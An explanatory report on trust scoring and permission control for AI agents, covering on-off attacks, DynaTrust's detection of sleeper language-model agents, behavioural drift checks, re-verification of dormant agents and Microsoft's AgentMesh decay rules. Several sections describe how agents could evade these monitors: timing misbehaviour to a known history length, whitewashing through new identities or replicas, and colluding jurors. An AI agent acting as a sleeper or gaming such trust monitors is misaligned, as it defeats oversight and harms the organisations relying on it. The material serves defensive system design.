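*A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) proposes adaptive forgetting as a defence against on-off behaviour in networks where devices relay each other's messages. The forgetting factor depends on the agent's current score. The system uses a short memory for agents with high scores, so bad conduct shows up quickly, and a long memory for agents with low scores, so bad conduct takes longer to wear off.

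The table applies a simple version of this to a Beta score. Each agent starts with a long, spotless record.

| Forgetting factor | Rejections in a row that bring the score below 0.80 | Accepted jobs needed to get back to 0.80 after ten rejections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 throughout | 22 | None, as it is still above 0.80 |
| 0.9 throughout | 2 | 15 |
| 0.9 at 0.80 or above, 0.99 below | 2 | 30 |

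Adaptive forgetting reacts as fast as the short memory and doubles the work needed to recover, but it does little against an agent that misbehaves in short bursts. An agent that stops after two rejections needs three accepted jobs to return to 0.80 under either of the last two rules.

In simulations by Sun and colleagues, their trust system as a whole significantly improved network throughput and detected malicious devices effectively. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* proposes another system, O2Trust, which penalizes a device for its whole history of misbehaviour when calculating its trust.

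### TrustGuard's three-part score

Srivatsa and colleagues borrowed from control engineering, where a thermostat or cruise control often responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Their trust score for each time interval is:

score = α*R* + β*H* + γ*D*

*R* is the average rating in the current interval, *H* is a weighted average over a fixed number of earlier intervals, and *D* is *R* − *H*. The factor γ is small when conduct is improving and larger when it is getting worse.

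In one experiment, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. An agent with a history of 0.95 that drops to 0.50 in the current interval gets a score of 0.10 + 0.76 − 0.09, or 0.77. An agent with a history of 0.50 that improves to 0.95 gets 0.19 + 0.40 + 0.02, or 0.61. A change in conduct of the same size therefore lowers the first agent's score by 0.18 but raises the second's by only 0.11.

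Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making β, the weight on history, smaller than the γ for declines, so that a sudden fall outweighs a good history. However, they set the weights to 0.8 for history and 0.2 for declines, so their published results come from a version that penalizes sudden falls less than the one they recommend.

They also suggest a pessimistic way to calculate *H*, which weights each past interval by one divided by its rating, making *H* a harmonic mean instead of an ordinary average. With nine weekly intervals at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.87 and the harmonic mean is 0.51. Such a large drop for one bad week may be right for an agent that releases payments, but it seems too harsh for one that drafts reports.

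To compare settings, Srivatsa and colleagues measured the long-run average of a malicious agent's actual conduct minus its trust score. This gap is large if the agent has to behave much better than its score suggests, and close to zero if its score matches its conduct. They simulated a network of 1,024 members in which the malicious ones switched between good and bad conduct every ten time units. With a simple average, the gap was close to zero. With their formula, the gaps for histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02.

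The jump between 10 and 15 happens because the longer history covers more than one full spell of bad conduct. An agent that knows the length of the history can time its switches between good and bad conduct to match it, and Srivatsa and colleagues found that this minimised the agent's cost. The cost was also lower when the agent switched at regular intervals than when it switched at random times or changed gradually. A designer should keep the length of the history secret, or make it longer than an attacker would be willing to behave well.

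Long histories take up storage, so Srivatsa and colleagues summarise older intervals in groups that double in length. The latest interval has its own value, the two before it share one, the four before those share another, and so on. Eight values cover 255 intervals, which is more than eight months if the intervals are days. In their test, an agent that had behaved badly for 100 time units recovered within 10 when the system stored only 10 intervals, but not when the system used the eight summary values.

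The formula needs a rating for every interval, but a dormant agent has none while it is idle. Entering zero for an idle week would make inactivity look like a sudden drop in performance. Repeating the last rating would let an agent raise its score by doing one good week's work and then waiting while copies of that week's rating pushed the bad weeks out of its history. It would be safer to freeze the history while the agent is idle and apply time decay separately.

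### How DynaTrust finds sleeper agents

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies asymmetric updating to groups of language-model agents to catch sleeper agents, which behave well and gain trust until a particular condition triggers harmful behaviour. The system represents the group as a graph, with agents as points and permitted communication channels as lines. Each agent has a trust score, and the graph changes when a score falls too low.

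Whenever one agent sends an instruction to another, a small language model screens it. Clearly harmless instructions go through. For the rest, DynaTrust assembles a jury of agents that have high trust scores and know the subject. Each juror gives the instruction a risk rating from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful. The system then calculates:

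risk = total weight of the "harmful" votes / total weight of all votes

A juror's weight is its trust score multiplied by its confidence. Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and confidence levels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. If only the first votes "harmful", the risk is its share of the total weight, 0.81/1.75, or 0.46. Mittal points out that language models are poorly calibrated about their own competence, so their stated confidence is a weak basis for these weights.

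The verdict then updates the sender's Beta score. A safe instruction adds *w* to the good evidence, and an unsafe one adds *w* × Ψ to the bad evidence, where *w* is higher for critical tasks and Ψ is a penalty factor. Li and colleagues say only that Ψ is much greater than 1. If Ψ were 10 and *w* were 1, one unsafe instruction would lower the invoice agent's score from 0.86 to 19/32, or 0.59, and the agent would need 33 safe ones to get back to 0.80.

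When an agent's score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts all the agent's connections and starts a replica in its place. The replica has the same role and neighbours, but an empty memory and a fresh trust score.

### What the DynaTrust tests found

Li and colleagues tested the system on groups of agents that write and check code. Some of the coding agents were sleepers, and the tasks included one attack for every five ordinary programming problems. They ran the tests in four frameworks for building agent groups (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

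DynaTrust stopped 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence that examines each interaction without remembering previous ones. These figures exclude attacks that the language model refused by itself. Li and colleagues write that DynaTrust's rate stayed above 86% in every case, but their detailed results include a rate of 85.4% for AutoGen with DeepSeek's model.

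DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. Groups of agents using it completed 84.9% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 85.4% without any defence. A stricter policy that isolated an agent after a single failed check stopped slightly more attacks (94.8%), but it flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and reduced task completion to 66.5%. This is good evidence for designing scores so that an occasional error doesn't get an agent isolated.

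Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows their results, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model.

| Version | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening model only | 7% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 41% | 14.9% |
| Everything except changing trust scores | 80% | 6.6% |
| Complete system | 92% | 2.4% |

Using trust scores to track agents' past conduct stopped another 12% of attacks and cut false alarms by almost two thirds, although most of the protection was already there without the scores.

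False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when attacks are rare. In the test, where one task in six was an attack, about 89% of alarms would have been genuine. If one task in 1,000 were an attack and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only 4% would be. The finance department would investigate 24 false alarms for each real one, and its staff might start to ignore all alarms.

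### What DynaTrust leaves untested

In a longer, 100-turn example with 20 attacks, a sleeper's score dropped visibly after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but recovered a little each time. DynaTrust isolated the agent only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. Li and colleagues present this as tolerance of temporary lapses, but it fits poorly with their claim that one malicious act can cause trust to collapse rapidly. The jury can still block individual instructions while the agent remains connected, so the delay doesn't mean every earlier attack succeeded.

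The delay could be much longer in a system that runs for months. DynaTrust never discounts old evidence, so every safe act makes the score harder to move. With a penalty factor of 10, an agent with 100 safe acts would reach the isolation threshold after 24 unsafe ones, and an agent with 1,000 would reach it after 234. A forgetting factor would limit this build-up, but Li and colleagues did not include one, and they tested neither dormancy nor decay over time. A sleeper that did nothing for two months would return with the same score.

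The replica is another weak point, because by turn 72 it had a score of about 0.95 after only a few harmless interactions. Its empty memory solves the problem if someone had tampered with the original agent's memory. If the fault is in the language model or a shared tool, the replica has it too, and the system itself has in effect whitewashed the agent.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest, so a coordinated group that dominated one subject could protect its own members. They also note that voting adds delay and cost. The experiments covered only code generation, where tests can show whether a program works. A jury has much less to check when it judges an accounting or negotiating agent.

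### Throwing out evidence after a version change

Some events, such as a new model version, are more informative about an agent than another month of outcomes. Mittal proposes that all earlier evidence should expire when the version changes, and that the agent should then be validated again. Claims about an agent's ability would also expire after a set period, such as 30 days after the evaluation behind them. The proposal is conceptual, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

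Expiring everything after an update is simple but often excessive. In the earlier example of the department's logs, only 18 of 54 changes noticeably altered an agent's success rate. If a third of updates matter and the neutral value is 0.5, the invoice agent's expected reliability straight after an update is 0.5 + 0.364 × 2/3, or 0.74, compared with 0.5 under full expiry. The agent loses permission to post to the ledger in both cases, but at 0.74 it can still prepare entries for approval.

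Frequent updates make full expiry impractical for agents with little work. If a provider releases a new version every month, an agent that does one job a week never has more than about four outcomes on record. If all four jobs are accepted, its score is 0.83, with a 95% range that starts at 0.48.

Full expiry also helps bad agents. The score of the agent with 2 accepted and 18 rejected jobs would rise from 0.14 to 0.5 as soon as its owner changed a version number. As after a period of silence, the score shouldn't rise until the agent has done enough new work.

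A provider can also replace a model without changing the version label. The system can detect this by regularly running test tasks with known answers and checking whether the agent's answers change. The test tasks have to resemble real ones, or an agent could recognise them and behave well only on them.

### Noticing a change in what an agent does

An agent can change its behaviour while every job still looks correct, as the postmark-mcp package did. In such cases the outcomes are useless, but the mix of actions may give the agent away. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, propose a behavioural score that compares an agent's latest actions with the expected ones:

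behavioural score = average similarity between actual and expected actions over the last *w* actions

They add this to separate scores for reputation, past performance and rule compliance, each with its own weight. The combined score then decays towards zero over time.

Averaging hides the unusual actions that the behavioural score is supposed to detect. Suppose the invoice agent takes 50 actions, and in five of them it exports supplier bank details, which it has never done before. If those five have a similarity of 0 and the others have a similarity of 1, the behavioural score is 0.90. Because that score has a quarter of the total weight, the combined score falls by only 0.025. The system should treat the exports as an alarm and suspend the relevant permission at once, whatever the combined score.

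Unfamiliar actions are easy to define, but detecting a change in the proportion of familiar ones requires a threshold. If emails normally make up 5% of the invoice agent's actions, about one in 400 groups of 20 actions would contain five or more emails by chance. With that threshold, a department that checks 40 agents ten times a day would get about one false alarm a day. Legitimate changes in the mix of actions, at the end of the month or when somebody assigns a new task, would cause more.

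The response should therefore be quick and easy to reverse. Pausing exports until a person has checked the logs delays an honest agent by an hour or so. Recording a failure would lower its score for months, even though nobody has yet found anything wrong with its work.

### Passing distrust to an agent's partners

When one agent turns out to be compromised, its partners may be affected too, because they may have accepted its corrupted work or depend on the same stolen key. Mittal proposes letting reputation spread along the graph of who delegates to whom, so that an agent gains some standing when trusted agents vouch for it. Distrust could spread along the same links.

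A partner's score should fall in proportion to the probability that it is also compromised. If that probability is 10% and a compromised agent has a reliability of zero, a partner at 0.90 should fall to 0.81 and keep its permission to post. At 15%, it would fall to 0.77 and lose that permission, although 85 out of 100 such partners would not be compromised.

Distrust can also spread much further than the evidence justifies. Suppose each agent has ten partners and passes on 30% of any loss of trust to each of them. The first agent's partners lose a combined 3 times its own loss, and if their partners don't overlap, the next group loses a combined 9 times the first agent's loss. The total grows at each step whenever the number of partners times the share passed on is more than 1. A coordinating agent that works with everyone would spread distrust through the whole department, and a hostile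 agent could damage others simply by working with them.

Shared blame causes a similar problem when agents work in sequence. In Mittal's example, three agents are each right 85% of the time, so the final result is right only about 61% of the time. If the system marks all three down whenever the result is wrong, each agent's recorded success rate will eventually fall to about 61%. Yet when the result is wrong, the chance that any particular agent made a mistake is only about 39%. Checking the work between steps takes more work, but it lets the system mark down only the agents that made mistakes.

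Gholami and colleagues use the links between agents more cautiously. In their model, each device combines its neighbours' opinions of another device and gives more weight to neighbours it trusts. When a device loses trust in a neighbour, that neighbour's opinions have less influence, but the devices the neighbour has worked with do not lose trust as a result.

The finance department could follow the same principle by removing any ratings that the compromised agent gave. Suppose a partner has a score of 0.88 from 27 accepted and 3 rejected jobs, and the compromised agent approved 12 of the 27. Removing those approvals leaves 15 accepted and 3 rejected jobs, which lowers the score to 0.80. A general penalty might lower it much more, and the department can reverse this reduction by having someone else review the 12 jobs.

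Corrected ratings don't remove corrupted data that a partner has already stored. DynaTrust deletes the isolated agent's memory but not its neighbours' memories, which may still contain harmful material the agent passed on earlier. The department should trace which files and messages came from the compromised agent and pause its partners' high-risk permissions until somebody has checked that material.

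## Linking the score to permissions and bringing a dormant agent back

The finance department's boundary of 0.80 for posting to the ledger has been arbitrary until now. The department can derive it from the cost of letting an agent post a wrong entry and the cost of making someone approve a correct one.

### The score at which access pays for itself

Suppose a wrong entry costs $40 to find and correct, and a needless approval costs $10 of a reviewer's time. If the agent's next job will be good with probability *p*, letting it post costs (1 − *p*) × $40 on average, and refusing costs *p* × $10. The two are equal when:

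*p* = cost of a wrong grant / (cost of a wrong grant + cost of a wrong refusal)

This gives 40/50, or 0.80. Above that score, letting the agent post has the lower expected cost. The formula applies a general rule that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives for automated classification, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

The break-even score depends on which costs the department counts. If review costs $10 for every entry, including the bad ones, refusing always costs $10 and the break-even score is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. The first formula gives 0.998 for releasing payments, where a mistake might cost $5,000. An agent would need 499 accepted jobs and no rejections to reach that score, so it makes more sense to keep a person in charge of payments.

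Both formulas assume that every failure costs the same. In the earlier example with three causes of change, the invoice agent had a 4.5% chance of being under an intruder's control on day 60. If an intruder with ledger access would do $5,000 of damage, this risk alone adds $225 to the expected cost of letting the agent back in, while each approval saves only $10. No plausible success rate on invoices makes up for this, so the department has to handle the risk of an intruder separately.

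Published boundaries rarely come from such calculations. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) scores an agent as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, then maps the score to one of six levels of authority. The paper describes these weights and its thresholds as uncalibrated design values. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), a proposal for telecoms networks, sets default thresholds of 80 for trusting a tool and 20 for revoking trust. It recommends stricter settings for safety-critical services and notes that looser ones reduce false alarms but leave a bad tool in use for longer.

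A long-dormant agent may need a status outside the trust scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has five tiers of autonomy and a separate status, U, for an agent with no available reliability claim. When an agent has this status, the organisation must fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk. A separate status seems better than the bottom tier, which could suggest that somebody has checked the agent's work and found it poor.

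### Separate boundaries for gaining and losing access

With a single boundary, an agent can gain and lose the same permission every few jobs. For example, an agent with 15 accepted jobs and 3 rejected has a score of exactly 0.80. One more rejection lowers the score to 0.76 and ends the agent's permission to post, and four accepted jobs then restore both. Each switch means extra work for the reviewers, even though the agent is no better or worse.

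The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a higher threshold for gaining a permission than for losing it. If the department requires 0.85 to start posting and 0.75 to continue, this agent keeps its permission after one rejection. A second rejection lowers its score to 0.73, and it then needs 18 accepted jobs in a row to qualify again. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which an agent reverses a decision only if the gain exceeds a set margin. It also warns that slow reactions can cause swings too, so the margin can be too wide as well as too narrow.

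Hysteresis is a poor fit for decay, which moves a good score in only one direction and so can't cause flicker. At 1% a day, the invoice agent's score falls below 0.80 after 19 idle days and below 0.75 after 37, so the lower boundary would let a dormant agent keep its access almost twice as long. The department can therefore use 0.75 for working agents and 0.80 for idle ones.

Some designs also make access easier to lose than to gain. In *SAFEFLOW* (2025), an agent that mishandles information at one level of trust loses access to that level at once. Promotion requires a high Beta score, such as 0.98, and larger promotions require more evidence. Under the plain Beta formula, an agent would need 49 clean jobs to exceed 0.98. The telecoms proposal instead moves a tool one step at a time, even when its score falls through several thresholds at once. This is sensible for restoring access, but a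 tool that has just turned hostile would keep permissions it should have lost.

### Combining several trust signals

A returning agent may pass some checks and fail others. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine the results so that a good result can't hide a bad one. It scores an agent on five layers: epistemic (whether the agent is accurate and knows when it might be wrong), behavioural, role, social and institutional. Each layer has a Beta-style score with a forgetting factor and an extra penalty for failures.

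Some layers depend on others, so a low score in one reduces the scores that rest on it:

effective score = own score × (1 − *c* × (1 − prerequisite's score))

Here *c* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strong the dependence is. If *c* is 0.5, an agent with an epistemic score of 0.30 and a behavioural score of 0.90 has an effective behavioural score of 0.90 × 0.65, or 0.585. A layer with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each.

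The system then combines the effective scores with a power mean, which raises each score to a negative power, averages the results and reverses the operation, so the lowest scores count most. With equal weights and the power of −6 that Nipu and colleagues used, these two layers' scores of 0.30 and 0.90 combine to 0.34, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60. The weights also shift towards whichever layer has recently caused the most harm.

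To receive a permission, an agent has to meet a threshold for the combined score and further thresholds for the layers that matter most to that permission. The system repeats the calculation at every step and grants permissions as short-lived tokens, which it can withdraw.

Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent whose layers were all about 90% reliable for the first 80 steps. Its epistemic reliability then fell to 30%, while its behaviour stayed 93% reliable. With a threshold of 0.55, the agent lost its high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop, over 400 runs. A rule based only on behaviour would never have withdrawn the permission.

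The speed is less impressive than it looks. Failures counted three times as much as successes, so a layer that is 90% reliable settles at a score of 0.75. According to the paper's formula, three steps at 30% reliability would lower that score only to about 0.68, which suggests that the combined score was already barely above the threshold. An honest agent's score would fall about as far after two failed epistemic checks in a row, which happens about once every 110 steps at a 10% failure rate. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lose permissions. They also drew the check results at random from probabilities they chose, so the simulation doesn't show whether real checks can detect an unreliable model.

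The forgetting factor is applied at each step, so a dormant agent's scores would stay the same. Its tokens would expire, but it could get new ones as soon as it returned. The most useful idea for dormancy is that one failed requirement can block access, so an agent whose identity nobody can confirm should not get access, no matter how good its record is.

### Why unused credentials should still expire

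A low score restricts an agent only where software checks the score before acting on the agent's requests. The coordinating agent may stop sending work to an agent at 0.47, but that agent's key still opens the ledger if the ledger checks only keys. A supplier's website or a cloud service doesn't receive the score, so the agent's key still works there too. Even the department's lowest tier lets an agent read copies of the books, which may be all an intruder wants.

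The department therefore needs a separate rule that cancels unused credentials after a set period, whatever the score. It can keep the agent's record, since cancelling a key doesn't erase its outcomes. If the agent runs quarterly, the department can issue a key for each run and let it expire when the run ends. The main drawback is that an owner has to ask for a new key, but the request also lets the department check that the agent still has an owner.

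### Sending a score to another organisation

An organisation that uses another company's agent may receive the agent's score without the record behind it, so it needs to know how old the score is. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), part of a proposed protocol for communication between agents called AGTP, requires every score to include the time at which the issuer calculated it. If the time is missing, the recipient must treat the agent as having no score, although the agent's identity document is still valid.

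The issuer's digital signature covers both the score and the time, so nobody can attach a new date to an old score without breaking the signature. The recipient must check the signature, confirm that the score is between 0 and 1, decide whether it recognises the issuer, and compare the score's age with a limit. Hood recommends stricter limits for riskier actions:

| Action | Maximum age of the score |
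|---|---|
| Read-only queries | 24 hours |
| Tasks with no effect outside the system | 1 hour |
| Writing data and other outside changes | 5 minutes |
| Delegating with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and financial transactions | 30 seconds |

These limits don't fit well with Hood's advice that issuers refresh scores at least every five minutes for agents that make purchases. An issuer that refreshed scores exactly every five minutes would have a score fresh enough for a purchase only 10% of the time.

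The larger problem is that the timestamp shows when the issuer calculated the score, not when the agent last worked. An issuer could recalculate the invoice agent's static 0.86 every 30 seconds for 60 days, and every copy would pass the freshness check. Hood leaves the formula to the issuer, so the score doesn't have to fall with time. One suggested input is time in service, which would give older agents with a clean history higher scores than new ones, so an agent's score could even rise while it is dormant.

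A recipient therefore needs the date of the last checked outcome, the amount of evidence and the decay rule. Without the decay rule, it might apply decay twice. If the issuer has already lowered the invoice agent's score to 0.70 and the recipient applies decay for the same 60 days, the score falls to 0.61. The draft lets issuers add their own measures on a scale from 0 to 1, so an issuer could use one to report the share of the evidence that remains after decay.

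Hood's specification is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is not itself a standard. Hood describes it as an early working draft with several placeholders. Version 03 is dated 30 October 2026 and expires on 3 May 2027. The draft has no procedure yet for withdrawing a verified identity when an organisation loses control of its web domain, which could easily happen while an agent is dormant.

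### The return procedure

When somebody wants to use a dormant agent again, the department should carry out re-verification in this order:

1. **Confirm the owner and identity.** A person contacts the registered owner through a channel the agent doesn't control, and asks whether they requested its return and what job it will do. If nobody owns the agent, the department should retire it.
2. **Renew the credentials.** The department cancels every old key, token and open session, then gives new ones to the confirmed owner. It also closes any web address that can start the agent without proof of who is calling.
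3. **Compare the agent with its last known version.** This covers the model, prompt, tools and software libraries. If something has changed, the department discounts the old record as it would after any version change.
4. **Run low-risk tasks with known answers.** The agent works on copies and can't write to the ledger. The tasks should include current invoice formats, because an unchanged agent could pass all its old tests and still fail on a supplier's new layout.
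5. **Restore permissions in steps.** The agent regains one permission at a time, and each step requires new evidence.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four levels that would suit the last step. At "shadow", an agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At "assist", a person approves each one. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks some of its work, and at "full" it acts freely, with an audit afterwards. The levels apply to individual skills, so the invoice agent could reconcile payments freely while its ledger entries still need approval. Agents can't edit their own levels, and actions such as large refunds always need approval. The paper doesn't specify how outcomes should move a skill from one level to the next.

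The share of work that people check at the third level determines how much damage a bad agent can do. If reviewers check one entry in five at random, the agent will make five bad entries on average, up to and including the first one they catch. This average is the same whether the agent gets 5% or 50% of its entries wrong, although the catch takes longer at 5%. If each bad entry costs $40, the average total is $200.

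### What five clean jobs show

A run of successes is weak evidence that an agent is fit to return, and fast decay makes this problem worse. Suppose the invoice agent's outcomes fade at 5% a day. After 60 days, its 20 past jobs together count as much as one new job, and its score is 1.90/3.00, or 0.63. Five accepted jobs then raise it to 6.90/8.00, or 0.86, its score before the break. An active agent with 13 recent jobs accepted and 7 rejected starts at almost the same score, 0.64, but would need 32 accepted jobs in a row to get above 0.85.

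The restored score of 0.86 is also based on much less evidence. The 95% range for the agent's true success rate now starts at about 0.57, compared with 0.70 before the break. An agent that gets 60% of its jobs right has an 8% chance of passing five in a row, and one that gets 80% right has a 33% chance.

A longer test is better, but demanding a perfect result excludes many good agents:

| Test | Pass rate of an agent that is right 80% of the time | Pass rate of an agent that is right 95% of the time |
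|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, no errors | 33% | 77% |
| 14 tasks, no errors | 4% | 49% |
| 30 tasks, up to 2 errors | 4% | 81% |

The last two tests are equally good at rejecting the weaker agent, but the 30-task test accepts far more good agents and covers more kinds of invoice. Still, results on 30 easy tasks are little help in predicting how an agent will handle a difficult one.

Test jobs can't expose an intruder who does them all correctly, however many there are. If any intruder would do so, five clean results raise the chance that the invoice agent has been taken over from 4.5% to about 14%, because they make the other kinds of change less likely but are exactly what an intruder would produce. The checks on the owner and the credentials therefore come before the test jobs. Once the department has cancelled the old keys, an intruder who has only those keys can't take the test.

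### When a low score means no work

If the coordinating agent always chooses the agent with the highest score, a dormant agent may never get the chance to take a test or regain trust.

*Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion* (Konorski, 2016) shows how low trust can lead to even lower trust. In its simulations, agents gave each other better or worse service according to their trust values, and a central system gave more weight to reports from trusted agents. A quarter of the agents were dishonest and colluded. When the system multiplied old reports by 0.6 for each cycle of age, it could no longer separate honest agents from dishonest ones, and the agents ended up denying one another service. The collapse also depended partly on how the system sorted agents into groups. Agents met at random, so Konorski didn't test what happens when low scores prevent meetings altogether.

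The remedy is to reserve some low-risk jobs for agents with little recent evidence. The department might set aside 5% of its 200 simple jobs a week, which gives ten agents one trial each. A person checks every result, so a mistake does little harm, and the department assigns the jobs at random so that an agent can't tell which are trials.

The faster scores decay, the more trials an agent needs. If an agent is right 90% of the time, gets one trial a week and has a decay rate of 1% a day, its score under outcome fading levels off at about 0.85. At 5% a day, each result has lost 30% of its weight by the time the next one arrives, and the score levels off at about 0.75. The agent would then stay below the 0.80 boundary, so the department would need to offer more trials or use slower decay.

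Some of these jobs will go to bad agents, because the trials are how the department finds out which agents are bad. The department doesn't have to offer trials to agents that have no owner or no further use.

### When a new name scores higher than an old one

An owner can also escape a low score by deleting the agent and registering it again. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) points out that a neutral starting score rewards this kind of whitewashing when it is higher than a badly rated user's score. In the finance department, the bad agent with 2 jobs accepted and 18 rejected would need 73 accepted jobs in a row to reach 0.80, but only 3 if it were registered under a new name.

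Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to show that easy name changes lead a community to treat newcomers badly. In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. A fixed share of players leaves after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

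If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. Cheating then leaves a player worse off, so everyone cooperates. If players can change names easily, one can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and come back as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. Players could prevent this by all refusing to cooperate once anyone cheats, but a single mistake would then end cooperation across the whole community.

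A more robust arrangement is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. Players then have a reason to keep their names, because a new name is worth less than an old one in good standing. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. This loss arises because players can change names freely, and it falls mainly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

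Supervised work is a form of dues, and three jobs is very few. The department could require 30 checked jobs before any new agent posts to the ledger, whatever its score. These dues would be less wasteful than those in Friedman and Resnick's model, because supervised jobs also show how good the agent is. In the model, a reputation only motivates players and gives no information about their skill.

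Decay can give good agents a reason to change names too. The department can prevent this by setting a floor so that decay alone never takes a good agent's score below a newcomer's. The floor has to account for unusually high priors. If new copies of a well-tested agent start at 0.80, the invoice agent's owner could replace it after 60 idle days and gain 0.10. A new copy may deserve some of that advantage because it has new credentials and known software. The dormant agent should get the same credit once its credentials and software have been checked.

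Owners outside the company may have more to gain from cheating. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either keep working honestly or cheat once and start again. A good reputation gives the agent more to lose but also brings it larger jobs to cheat on. Reputation alone keeps it honest only if rebuilding that reputation is slow or costly compared with the immediate gain.

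Suppose an outside agent could steal $5,000 and would lose $3,000 of income while it rebuilt its reputation. A deposit of more than $2,000, which the owner forfeits for misconduct, would make the theft unprofitable. If the department catches only half of such thefts, the deposit must exceed $7,000. Gatta and colleagues note that larger deposits also make honest work more expensive. Friedman and Resnick found a similar problem with entry fees, since a fee high enough to deter wealthy players can keep poorer ones out.

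Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one per community, and encryption can prevent even the intermediary from linking it to the person. People can still use ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion. For software, the identifier has to belong to the owner, who could otherwise make endless copies of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see which agents have the same owner.

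This also makes it harder to build a false reputation for a new name. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents registered under ERC-8004, a proposed system of public identity and reputation records on the Ethereum blockchain. Of the validly registered agents that offered a service, 81% had received feedback that the researchers flagged as coming from fake identities. Among those agents that also had other feedback, removing the suspect ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. An owner with enough fake customers could quickly complete any number of "clean jobs", so the department should count only those that its own reviewers have checked.

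Inside the company, the department can link each agent's record to its owner and purpose instead of its name. If the owner deletes the invoice agent and registers another for the same work, the new agent inherits the old one's record of failures until the owner shows what has changed.

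## Checking a published design: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

The Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software for controlling what AI agents can do. Microsoft announced it on 2 April 2026 in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. One component, AgentMesh, lowers the trust scores of silent agents. A company that installs it gets default decay settings, so it matters whether those settings are sensible.

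AgentMesh scores run from 0 to 1,000. In Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), the component's identity specification, a new agent starts at 500. The tiers are:

| Tier | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900 |
| Trusted | 700 |
| Standard | 500 |
| Probationary | 300 |
| Untrusted | 0 |

The score combines five weighted ratings: policy compliance (25%), security (25%), output quality (20%), efficient use of resources (15%), and cooperation with other agents (15%).

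Microsoft's stated reason for decay is that trust has to be demonstrated continually. In *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a Microsoft blog post dated 9 April, mosiddi writes that an agent trusted last week but silent since then "gradually becomes untrusted". This reason doesn't indicate how fast trust should decay, because it doesn't identify what might have changed during the silence or how often such changes happen.

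### Versions and dates

Microsoft last updated the toolkit's .NET packages on 29 May 2026, to version 4.0.0. The library for the Rust programming language has also reached 4.0.0, but the introduction to Microsoft's *AgentMesh Rust crate* lists the tiers without mentioning decay. The decay rules come from three other places:

- The identity specification is a draft dated 17 May 2026.
- The Rust rule is in the source code of Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, an earlier release.
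- Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, which has no date, gives a third rule.

Anyone installing version 4.0.0 should therefore check its code to see whether the 3.2.2 rate still applies. Microsoft's *Changelog* page contains only a notice that documentation is coming, so it doesn't show when or why the rates changed. The toolkit is still a public preview, and the consultancy Rubinlake, in *Agent Governance Toolkit Assess*, advises companies to wait for stable packages before committing to it in production, and to fix the exact version they use until then.

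Microsoft's specifications don't settle which rule is correct. *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a companion specification, recommends decay but leaves the formula to each implementation. The 2026 specification requires decay but labels its rate and floor as defaults. Two systems could follow the specifications and still give the same silent agent very different scores.

### Sixty days of silence under three rules

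The identity specification subtracts 2 points for every hour since the agent's last positive signal, down to a minimum of 100. The Rust library multiplies the score by 0.95 every hour, with no floor above zero. The calibration guide subtracts nothing for the first seven days, then 2 points a day, with a minimum of 700 for verified partners.

The table follows an agent that starts at 900 and then does nothing.

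| Time since last activity | Identity specification | Rust library 3.2.2 | Calibration guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 852 | 263 | 900 |
| 7 days | 564 | 0 | 900 |
| 14 days | 228 | 0 | 886 |
| 30 days | 100 | 0 | 854 |
| 60 days | 100 | 0 | 794 |
| Falls below 700 | After 100 hours | After 5 hours | Never |
| Falls below 500 | After 200 hours | After 11.5 hours | Never |
| Reaches its lowest value | After 400 hours | After about 6 days | On day 107 |

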